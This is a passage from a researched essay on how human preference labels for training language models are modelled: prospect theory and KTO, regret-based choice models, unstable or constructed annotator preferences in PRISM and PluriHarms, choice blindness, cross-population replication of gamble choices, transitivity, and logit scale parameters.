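Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth they end up with. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a change x is

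v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses.

The exponent means each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Leaving aside the theory's separate rule for how people weigh probabilities, someone with this value function would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win about $250. The main findings about gambles have replicated well, but a developer can't learn from them what counts as a loss when someone reads a chatbot's answer.

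Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, gives one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed it in *KTO* (2024) as a way to train a language model directly, without a separate reward model. It needs no pairs, only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer, which makes it attractive for data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The reward r of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would now give. The value of an answer is then

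λ_D × S(β(r − z)) if it is desirable

λ_U × S(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are weights. Training minimizes the average shortfall of these values below their maximum. It therefore makes desirable answers more probable relative to the reference point, and undesirable ones less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's power function with the S-shaped curve because the power function was hard to optimize. The new curve still flattens in both directions away from the reference point.

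"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also skips the reward model but trains on pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though splitting the pairs into separate good and bad answers discards the information about which answer beat which.

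KTO's success does not show that annotators are loss-averse about text. Loss aversion would mean weighting undesirable answers more than desirable ones, but KTO weights them equally by default, so its success does not depend on a coefficient like 2.25. The "gains" and "losses" in the formula are also changes in the probability that a language model gives an answer. Annotators never see that probability, so they cannot feel a drop in it as a loss.

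The gains could equally well come from tolerance of bad labels. Bradley-Terry training gives the most influence to labels that contradict the model, including mistaken ones. KTO's curve is almost flat far from the reference point, so an answer five units on the wrong side has less than 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. This protects the model from labelling mistakes, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that people labelled correctly. A developer could want this curve for purely statistical reasons, regardless of what psychologists have found about gambles.

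Later comparisons have also been less favourable to KTO. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned several training methods separately and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. After an adjustment for answer length, KTO scored below DPO in all four set-ups. The training labels came from other AI models, so this comparison cannot settle how people judge answers either. A direct test would need human annotators and a reference point that the experimenter controls. For example, it could measure whether people mark an answer down more for falling short of what they were led to expect than they mark it up for exceeding it by the same amount.

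### Regret over behaviour

Some feedback concerns behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as two short clips of a robot or two stretches of an AI agent's work. The usual approach applies Bradley-Terry to the total reward R in each clip:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V(s) is the most reward anyone could still collect from situation s, and actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

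G = V(start) − R − V(end)

and the choice model becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(B) − G(A)))).

The formulas can make very different predictions. Suppose a delivery driver loses one point per step and gains 50 on arrival. In clip A the driver takes three steps towards a distant destination, and in clip B three steps away from it. Both clips total −3, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. Clip A has no regret, but clip B has a regret of 6, because the driver has wasted three steps and must take three more to retrace them. The regret formula therefore predicts that 99.8% of people prefer A.

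The two formulas can even predict opposite winners. In clip C the driver starts one step from the destination, wanders, and arrives on the third step. The clip totals 47 points, so the summed-reward formula predicts that it will almost certainly beat clip A. But the driver in clip C wasted two steps and the driver in clip A wasted none, so the regret formula gives clip A an 88% chance of winning. Clip C's lucky starting place raises its summed reward, but regret depends only on what the driver did from there.

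Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas on preferences from crowdworkers who watched pairs of clips from a simple delivery game of this kind. The regret formula predicted the workers' choices better. When the researchers inferred the game's rewards from the same preferences, the regret formula also led to better driving. This is stronger evidence than KTO's benchmark results, because the researchers compared the formulas' predictions with what people chose and knew the true rewards.

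The setting favoured the regret formula in one respect. The researchers had taught the workers the rules and rewards of a small game, so most could see roughly what the best route was. The group's later work on training people to follow a chosen preference model also suggests that which formula fits better may depend partly on the instructions people receive.

The two formulas make the same prediction for ordinary chatbot comparisons, where two answers respond to the same prompt and the exchange then ends. Because the prompt is the same and no later reward is possible, the best possible reward is the same for both answers. It cancels out, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The choice of formula matters when annotators judge part of a longer task, such as ten steps of a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug. Summed reward would count a test that passes during those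 steps, while regret would also count whether the agent had left the code easier or harder to fix.

Regret is harder to judge in that setting than in the delivery game. An annotator may not know that a one-line fix existed, so they may see nothing wrong with an agent that rewrote the whole file. The label then measures regret against what the annotator believed was possible, and a reward model trained on the assumption that the annotator knew the best solution will score the rewrite nearly as high as the one-line fix.

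## The case that many labels record no settled preference

According to the third view, some annotators have no settled preference and answer only because the task requires it. They might have answered differently an hour later or if the question had been worded differently. Drift-diffusion, prospect theory and the regret formula all assume that annotators have preferences and that developers only need a better formula to recover them, but a better formula can't recover information that these labels never contained.

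### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea comes from opinion polling. In the late 1950s, American survey researchers asked the same people the same political questions every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several issues people's answers correlated only weakly between interviews, as if many of them were answering at random. An answer from someone who has no opinion is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change substantially when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

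Psychologists found a less extreme problem, called constructed preference. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference while answering a question, based on whatever the question makes salient. In Slovic's 1971 experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the order of their preferences depended on how the researchers asked. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

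Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to RLHF. They argue that developers should find out whether labels are preferences before working on how to combine them. A non-attitude carries no information about anyone's values, so developers should discard it or give it little weight. A constructed preference carries some information, but it may not hold under another wording. They add a category for measurement artifacts, such as a high rating from someone who misread the answer, which developers should address by improving the task or the screening. The remaining labels are genuine preferences, though even these can be half-formed.

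A developer needs more than one answer from the same person to the same question to tell these categories apart. Even repeated answers may not reveal that annotators are judging different qualities. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still answer consistently.

### Two datasets with repeated judgments

In most preference datasets, no annotator sees the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items.

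The larger dataset is PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then held live conversations, 8,011 in total across 21 language models. They asked participants to spend two-thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at each turn for the participant to rate.

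*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) concerns the harmfulness of requests rather than the quality of answers. The researchers had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They chose many borderline prompts to study disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in each person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

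Both percentages include pairs on which a consistent person could give different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better.

The PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, four of which Ghafouri and colleagues judge to differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. People rated the second prompt 23 points more harmful on average, which looks more like good judgment than inconsistency.

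Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, but close to the 55% they found in a robustness check on a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Pairing the different models' replies to each opening message would produce about that many pairs, and people are supposed to rate those replies differently. If the pairs were formed that way, the 56% is weak evidence that annotators contradict themselves.

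### The 44 repeated exchanges

The most direct evidence comes from cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases in PRISM. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers then read each case and judged what had probably gone wrong.

They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game.

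Another 14 cases (32%) were classified as constructed preferences. In one, a model declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person rated the reply 87 and then 54. The reply could have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases were measurement artifacts, including one in which the model only repeated the user's message and received scores of 47 and 1. The last case, about whether someone who leads an insurrection can be a good person, was a genuine but unsettled preference.

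These percentages, including the 57%, don't show how common non-attitudes are among all PRISM ratings or RLHF labels. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the count leaves out anyone who rated a repeated exchange consistently. They acknowledge this limit.

The classification also depends partly on its own definitions. The researchers classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had already decided that nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about such exchanges. They assumed the opposite for contested subjects, so the same erratic behaviour would be classified differently there.

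Kirk and colleagues provide a comparison that doesn't select for conflicting scores. They found a different set of cases, coincidentally also 44, in which a participant received two or more identical replies, usually from closely related models. The participant's scores for these replies differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, and by no more than about 6 points in three-quarters of the cases. These scores are far more consistent than the conflicting cases suggest. But most of the identical replies appeared on the screen together, where the participant could see that they matched, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the scores would have been similar a week later.

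Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' repeats may have the same limitation. In one, a participant thanked the model for its advice, received a reply about investing, and rated that same reply once at 100 and once at 50. Both copies could have been on the screen at once, because PRISM showed two replies from the same model after the opening turn, and the participant is unlikely to have had the same exchange twice. If so, the participant may have given different ratings because they felt the two sliders ought to differ, not because their opinion changed over time.

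### When the wording changes

PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words, and these are a better test of constructed preferences. Across 281 comparisons, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

| Request | Average scores for the two wordings | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
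|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| How to look for weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The app and reactor requests produced large individual differences about equally often. For the app, some people rated one wording higher and some the other, so the differences cancelled out and the averages were almost equal. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, and one person scored the two requests 100 and 0. A developer who hired more annotators would reduce the effect of random differences on the averages, but would not remove the 15-point gap.

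The two wordings may not be equivalent. One app request asks for "detailed steps" and the other includes the phrase "without exploiting them". In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference that should lower the rating. By that reasoning, some people had reason to rate the two app requests differently.

### Majority labels that flip

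Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. To identify these annotators, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores.

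A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then repeatedly sampled five annotators and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as "harmful".

This ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. Someone who scores a harmless question about privacy at 10 and a request to stalk a neighbour at 90 gets a high ratio for telling the two apart, while someone who scores every prompt about privacy at 70 gets a low one. PluriHarms contains prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary somewhat within a theme.

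The same feature could also explain why annotators with low ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive, but people who consider a whole subject off limits would also have low ratios and give high scores.

The 18.6% figure is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half did. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine the two. Because PluriHarms was built around borderline cases, many prompts probably have average scores near 50, where a small change in who votes can reverse the verdict.

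### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

PRISM and PluriHarms both collect ratings, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested comparisons with a method psychologists developed to study choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome is not the one you chose. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then swapped in the rejected face and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

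Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers from an Anthropic dataset. On half the trials, they then had to explain their choice on a separate page that showed only the selected answer. On four of these trials per person, 200 in all, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

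In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The software recorded each choice before making the swap, so the swap did not corrupt any label. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, or that participants would have chosen differently if asked again. A diner may forget which of two wines they preferred and still pick the same one in every blind tasting. Wu did not measure how often people repeat their choices and leaves that to future work.

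Participants who didn't report the swap may still have noticed it. They may have blamed the website or felt that complaining wasn't worth the trouble. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap, counting those who described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine of them had reported nothing during the task.

Their written explanations are more informative. Wu had several language models classify them:

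| Explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the answer shown was not the one selected | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either answer | 35.5% |

In about a third of the cases, people still described what they had liked about their original choice, which suggests that they had based that choice on something they read. In 21%, they justified an answer they had just rejected, so developers should be wary of treating annotators' written reasons as a record of why they chose. These cases also suggest that some preferences were weak, since someone who felt strongly that one answer was better would probably have objected.

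Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, barely better than chance. This doesn't show whether individuals waver, since people with firm but differing preferences could agree just as rarely. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that experiment doesn't estimate how many real labels are unreliable.

### Treating inconsistency as a weak preference

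Defenders of random utility models can accept most of these findings, because these models already allow for inconsistent choices. If someone picks answer A 75% of the time, the model represents this as a modest preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference.

The same approach can handle some non-attitudes. As in the earlier example of careful readers and random clickers, annotators who choose at random narrow the score gap, but the answer the others prefer still scores higher. The model doesn't need to distinguish a person with no opinion from one who finds the answers equally good, since both choose each answer half the time.

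The approach fails when people without an opinion all choose by the same cue. Suppose 60% of annotators have a view and prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time. The other 40% have no view and always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The longer answer then receives 64% of the labels, and the reward model learns the opposite of what the people with a view prefer. This can't be detected from the labels alone, because a real preference for long answers would produce the same percentage. Position on the screen and formatting could have similar effects.

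The main dispute is over how often this happens, and Ghafouri and colleagues' data can't settle it. The reactor prompts show that wording can change an average rating, but they are only one pair. Ratings can also change without changing which reply someone prefers. The person who scored the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 would have preferred it both times to a reply scored 40. Kirk and colleagues expected some noise from the slider and suggest treating two replies as tied when their scores are within 5 to 10 points of each other.

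Political scientists had a similar argument about Converse's findings. In 1975, Christopher Achen argued that much of the instability came from vague survey questions, and that people's underlying opinions looked far more stable after correcting for measurement error. A comparison between two specific answers is usually less vague than a question about the proper role of government. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The Goldman Sachs prompts are consistent with this, since hardly anyone thought either wording was harmful and 89% of people scored the two nearly the same.

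### Inattention

Carelessness is a simpler explanation for many of the conflicting scores. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have moved the slider without reading, and someone who gives a high score to a reply that only repeats the user's message almost certainly didn't read it. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the type of content. But people probably read a reply about abortion more carefully than a reply to "Hello", so carelessness could also vary with content and produce the same pattern as non-attitudes.

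Whether annotators were careless or had no opinion matters mainly for the next round of labelling, because the labels they already gave are uninformative either way. Better pay, shorter sessions and stricter checks should reduce carelessness, but they won't help when an annotator has no opinion. For those cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that annotators can use without penalty.

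### Disagreements with identifiable causes

If many labels were arbitrary, disagreements between annotators should have no particular pattern. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for one in two datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used in their response-time study, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness. They set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

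The researchers read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes. The table gives the eight most common. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
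| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. They also found that ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models trained on these datasets favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A reward model that gave each answer a range of scores instead of a single score was better at identifying the pairs that divided annotators.

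PluriHarms gives further evidence that labels contain information about the people who supplied them. Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, accounted for 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' traits accounted for only 2% on their own and 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Still, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher scores. Adapting safety models to individual raters also improved predictions of their scores, which would be impossible if the scores were pure noise. Some of that improvement may come from learning which raters tend to give high scores to everything.

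Neither study shows that an individual's preferences are stable. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, not by asking the annotators, and three of the researchers who independently classified the same examples agreed only moderately. Length was the most common cause, but it is also an obvious cue that an annotator with no opinion could use to choose. Two annotators may disagree about a long answer because one likes detail and the other doesn't, or because one picked it without reading and the other read both answers.

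A developer could learn much more by asking annotators to judge some pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would spend another $250 to repeat 5% of them. Someone with a settled taste for short answers should choose the same answer again, while someone choosing at random would repeat their choice only half the time. A person who always picks the longer answer without reading would also choose consistently, so the developer would need to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

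## How well choice models carry over between human studies

AI answers are long and hard to compare, so inconsistent labels may come from that difficulty rather than a fault in the choice model. Choices between gambles or between consumer products allow a cleaner test of the model. Researchers have put similar questions to students, crowdworkers and people in many countries, so they can check whether a model that fits one group also predicts another group's choices.

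### From the laboratory to an online crowd

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compares two collections of choices between gambles. CPC15, assembled for a 2015 prediction competition, covers 150 problems and 446 students at two Israeli universities. Each student faced 30 problems, 25 times each, and received a show-up fee plus the winnings from one randomly selected choice. The other collection, choices13k, covers more than 13,000 problems and 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online jobs. Each worker faced 20 problems, ten times each, for 75 cents and a bonus. Its designers copied the laboratory interface as closely as they could.

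Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose the second gamble in each problem. Because CPC15 is too small to train a network from scratch, they first trained the networks on choices generated by a psychological model of laboratory behaviour, and then on real choices. They scored each network by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual shares, multiplied by 100.

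| Network | Error on CPC15 (laboratory) | Error on CPC18 (later laboratory data) | Error on choices13k (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| The same network with guessing and noise added | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Trained on online choices only | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
| Trained on artificial choices, then online ones | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

An error of 0.53 means that the laboratory network's predictions typically missed by about 7 percentage points. They missed by about 8 points on CPC18, which came from the same two universities, but by 17 points on the online data. A much larger training set did not prevent this loss of accuracy between settings, since the networks trained on choices13k did worse on the laboratory data than the one trained on 150 problems.

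Even a perfect model would have some error on the online data. Only about 20 people answered each online problem, compared with about 90 for each laboratory problem, so the online choice shares vary more by chance. The fair comparison for the online error of 2.77 is therefore the 1.00 that a similar network achieved after training on online choices, not the 0.53 that the network scored in the laboratory.

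The best clue to the cause comes from problems in which one gamble is better regardless of a person's taste for risk. Suppose gamble A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. Gamble B pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. A's chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower than B's, and for some amounts it is higher, so economists say that A stochastically dominates B. In the laboratory, people chose the dominant gamble 84% to 100% of the time in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

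Careless or confused choosing can explain why more people picked a gamble that nobody who prefers more money to less should want. More varied tastes cannot explain this, although they would also move shares closer to 50% on ordinary gambles.

Thomas and colleagues therefore added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. They assumed that 27.6% of online workers guessed, and that the rest chose like the students but less decisively, with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62:

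online share = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × S(0.62 × log-odds of the laboratory share)

where S is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns log-odds into a probability. A gamble that 95% of students choose should then attract 76% of online workers, and one that 70% of students choose should attract 59%. The more popular gamble stays more popular, but by less.

This lowered the error from 2.77 to 1.53, closing 70% of the gap to the network trained on online choices. The noisy version also came closer to an online-trained network than a regression did, even though the regression used dozens of features of the gambles to predict where the two networks would differ. Two numbers closed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the main difference was in how reliably people chose.

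But Thomas and colleagues estimated those two numbers from choices13k itself. Overfitting is unlikely with thousands of problems, yet nobody could have worked out from the laboratory data that 27.6% was the right figure. Adding the same noise raised the network's error on the laboratory data from 0.53 to 1.43.

The remaining 30% could reflect real differences in taste between Israeli students and American crowdworkers, or the shorter online sessions, which gave people less feedback. It may also arise because the noise formula is too simple. The formula never predicts more than 86% agreement, although online workers chose a few dominant gambles more often than that. The data contain only choice shares, so it is impossible to tell whether a quarter of the workers always guessed or everyone guessed a quarter of the time.

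### Prospect theory in 19 countries

Prospect theory's main findings have also replicated with new participants, though the effects were mostly weaker. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, 2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The original study had between 64 and 141 people per question.

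Kahneman and Tversky drew their conclusions by comparing people's answers to related questions. In one pair, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question only divides both chances by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person's preference should stay the same. The switch is an example of the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome.

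When Ruggeri's team pooled all the countries, 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated, including this one. Within single countries, 89% of the contrasts replicated. But 77% of the effects on individual questions were smaller than in 1979. On the question where 65% had preferred the 20% chance, people now split 51 to 49.

That even split explains the one contrast that failed to replicate. It tests the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risks when facing gains and take them when facing losses. In 1979, the odds of choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 were about 2.6 times as high for gains as for losses. In the replication, the ratio was 1.03. Two other contrasts that test the reflection effect also failed in some countries, while the other ten contrasts replicated in all 19.

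Prospect theory was consistent with 91% of people's pairs of answers, and expected utility with only 44%. But prospect theory would fit about 75% of pairs even if people answered at random, and expected utility would fit about 50%. Two questions with two options each allow four pairs of answers, of which prospect theory typically permits three and expected utility two.

Noisier answers could explain much of the shrinkage, because guessing pulls every share towards 50%. Luck in the original results could too, since small studies that become famous often overstate their effects. But neither fully explains the results from paid panels, which supplied about a quarter of the participants. On three questions, most paid participants chose the opposite of what prospect theory predicts, and random error should not reverse a majority in a large sample. Among the unpaid participants alone, all 13 contrasts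 replicated. The two groups came from different mixes of countries, so payment itself may not be the reason for the difference.

### The dispute over transitivity

A choice model that gives each option a fixed score assumes that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In 1969 Tversky set out to find people who break this rule. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. The chance of winning differs by only 1 in 24 between neighbouring gambles, so a person might ignore that difference and choose the bigger prize. The same person might choose the safer gamble when comparing the two ends of the range, where the difference in chances is hard to ignore, and their preferences would then be circular.

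Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose intransitively, and showed each of them every pair 20 times. He counted a person as preferring A to B if they chose A at least half the time, and reported that five of the eight had significantly intransitive preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in the statistical test and found that only one of them did.

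Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also objected to the definition in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. These choices look circular, but the adviser's preferences are transitive on any given day, because the adviser teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to that day's classroom.

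Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether a changing mixture of transitive rankings could produce a person's choices. If someone ranks C above A at some moment, they must at that moment also rank B above A or C above B. It follows that

P(C over A) ≤ P(B over A) + P(C over B).

The adviser passes this test because two-thirds is no more than one-third plus one-third. To pass, a person who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time can choose C over A at most 20% of the time.

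One of Tversky's eight participants clearly failed the test, and another was borderline. Among 107 other data sets, which pooled choices across people, four failed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. The researchers then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student failed, on two of the three sets.

Passing does not rule out a real cycle, because noise can hide one. Someone who follows a circular rule but makes the opposite choice a third of the time produces exactly the adviser's figures. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, tried to get around this by fitting specific models of how a person might weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes to Tversky's data and four replications. For 41 of 116 volunteers, the data strongly supported a version of these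 models in which majority choices run in a circle. For 27, the fitted model also broke the stricter condition that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed.

The best evidence that some of these cycles are real is that people's choices in one set of trials helped to predict whether they showed cycles in another. The first set was a screening session in two of the studies, and trials with other gambles or under time pressure in two others. Of 29 people whose choices in the first set suggested a circular pattern, 20 showed it in the main data, compared with five of 31 people whose choices did not. Still, Tversky designed these gambles to produce cycles, so cycles are probably much rarer in ordinary choices. Reanalysis has also raised doubts about other findings on choice. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp,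 2022) reanalyzed five experiments on context effects and reached partly different conclusions from the original reports.

Showing that people's preferences are transitive would not show that the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, because the model assumes much more. From the adviser's first two results, the product rule predicts that the adviser will choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop 80% of the time, but the actual figure is only 33%. The adviser's choices come from a random utility model in which the utilities shift together depending on the day, and no single set of scores can describe them. The same arithmetic applies to groups, so a cycle in users' votes on chatbots would not show that any one user's preferences are circular.

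### The scale parameter

Econometricians have long had a way to describe two groups that want the same things but choose with different amounts of noise. In a typical logit model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its characteristics, and

P(option) is proportional to exp( μ × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...) )

where the x's are characteristics such as price and travel time, the b's are taste weights, and μ is the scale parameter. It does the same job as β in Boltzmann rationality, so a larger μ means less noise.

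As with β and reward, researchers can estimate only the products μb₁, μb₂ and so on from one group's data. They usually set μ to 1 by convention, but *Multinomial logit*, lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, notes that the scale exists even though it cannot be identified.

Suppose one survey of commuters gives estimated weights of −0.50 per dollar and −0.10 per minute, and a second gives −0.25 and −0.05. In both surveys, a minute is worth 20 cents, or $12 an hour. The simplest explanation is that both groups have the same tastes and the second chose less consistently, rather than that the second cares half as much about money and time. The ratio of two weights does not depend on μ, so researchers can compare it across groups even though they cannot compare the weights themselves.

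Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test in 1993 for whether two data sets reflect the same tastes. The researcher first fits a separate model to each set, then fits a joint model that uses the same taste weights for both but lets the second set have its own scale. If the joint model fits almost as well as the separate models, the tastes agree up to scale. Only then does the researcher refit the joint model with one scale for both sets, to see whether the noise levels differ.

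With five taste weights, the separate models have ten free numbers, while the joint model has six, which are the five weights and the ratio of the two scales. Suppose the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is −1,000 for the separate models and −1,003 for the joint one. Twice the difference is 6, below the 5% chi-squared threshold of 9.5 for four degrees of freedom, so there is no evidence here that the tastes differ. If forcing the scales to be equal lowers the log-likelihood to −1,015, twice the further drop is 24, far above the threshold of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, so the groups differ in noise. With a small sample, the test may miss a real difference in tastes.

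Thomas and colleagues' noise model includes both a ratio of scales, 0.62, and guessing, which shrinks strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. A gamble that 70% of students choose keeps 45% of its log-odds online, while one that 99% choose keeps only 33%. Because of the guessing, a test with enough data would reject a pure difference in scale, even though the online workers may have had the same tastes as the students.

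The amount of noise in choices can also vary within a group, and one model lets it depend on the person or on the difficulty of the task. Davis, Burton and Kragt repeat a warning from Stephane Hess and John Rose that even models that allow for differences in both taste and noise may fail to separate the two.

A developer who combines labels from doctors and crowdworkers in one ordinary Bradley-Terry fit assumes both groups have the same scale. If the doctors choose more consistently, the fitted score gaps will be too small for the doctors and too large for the crowdworkers. Giving each group its own scale would fix this, provided the groups want the same things from an answer.

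### Stated and actual choices

In a discrete choice experiment, survey respondents make hypothetical choices between described options, such as two vaccines with different prices and side effects, and can usually refuse both. Researchers fit a logit or similar model to the answers and use it to forecast demand.

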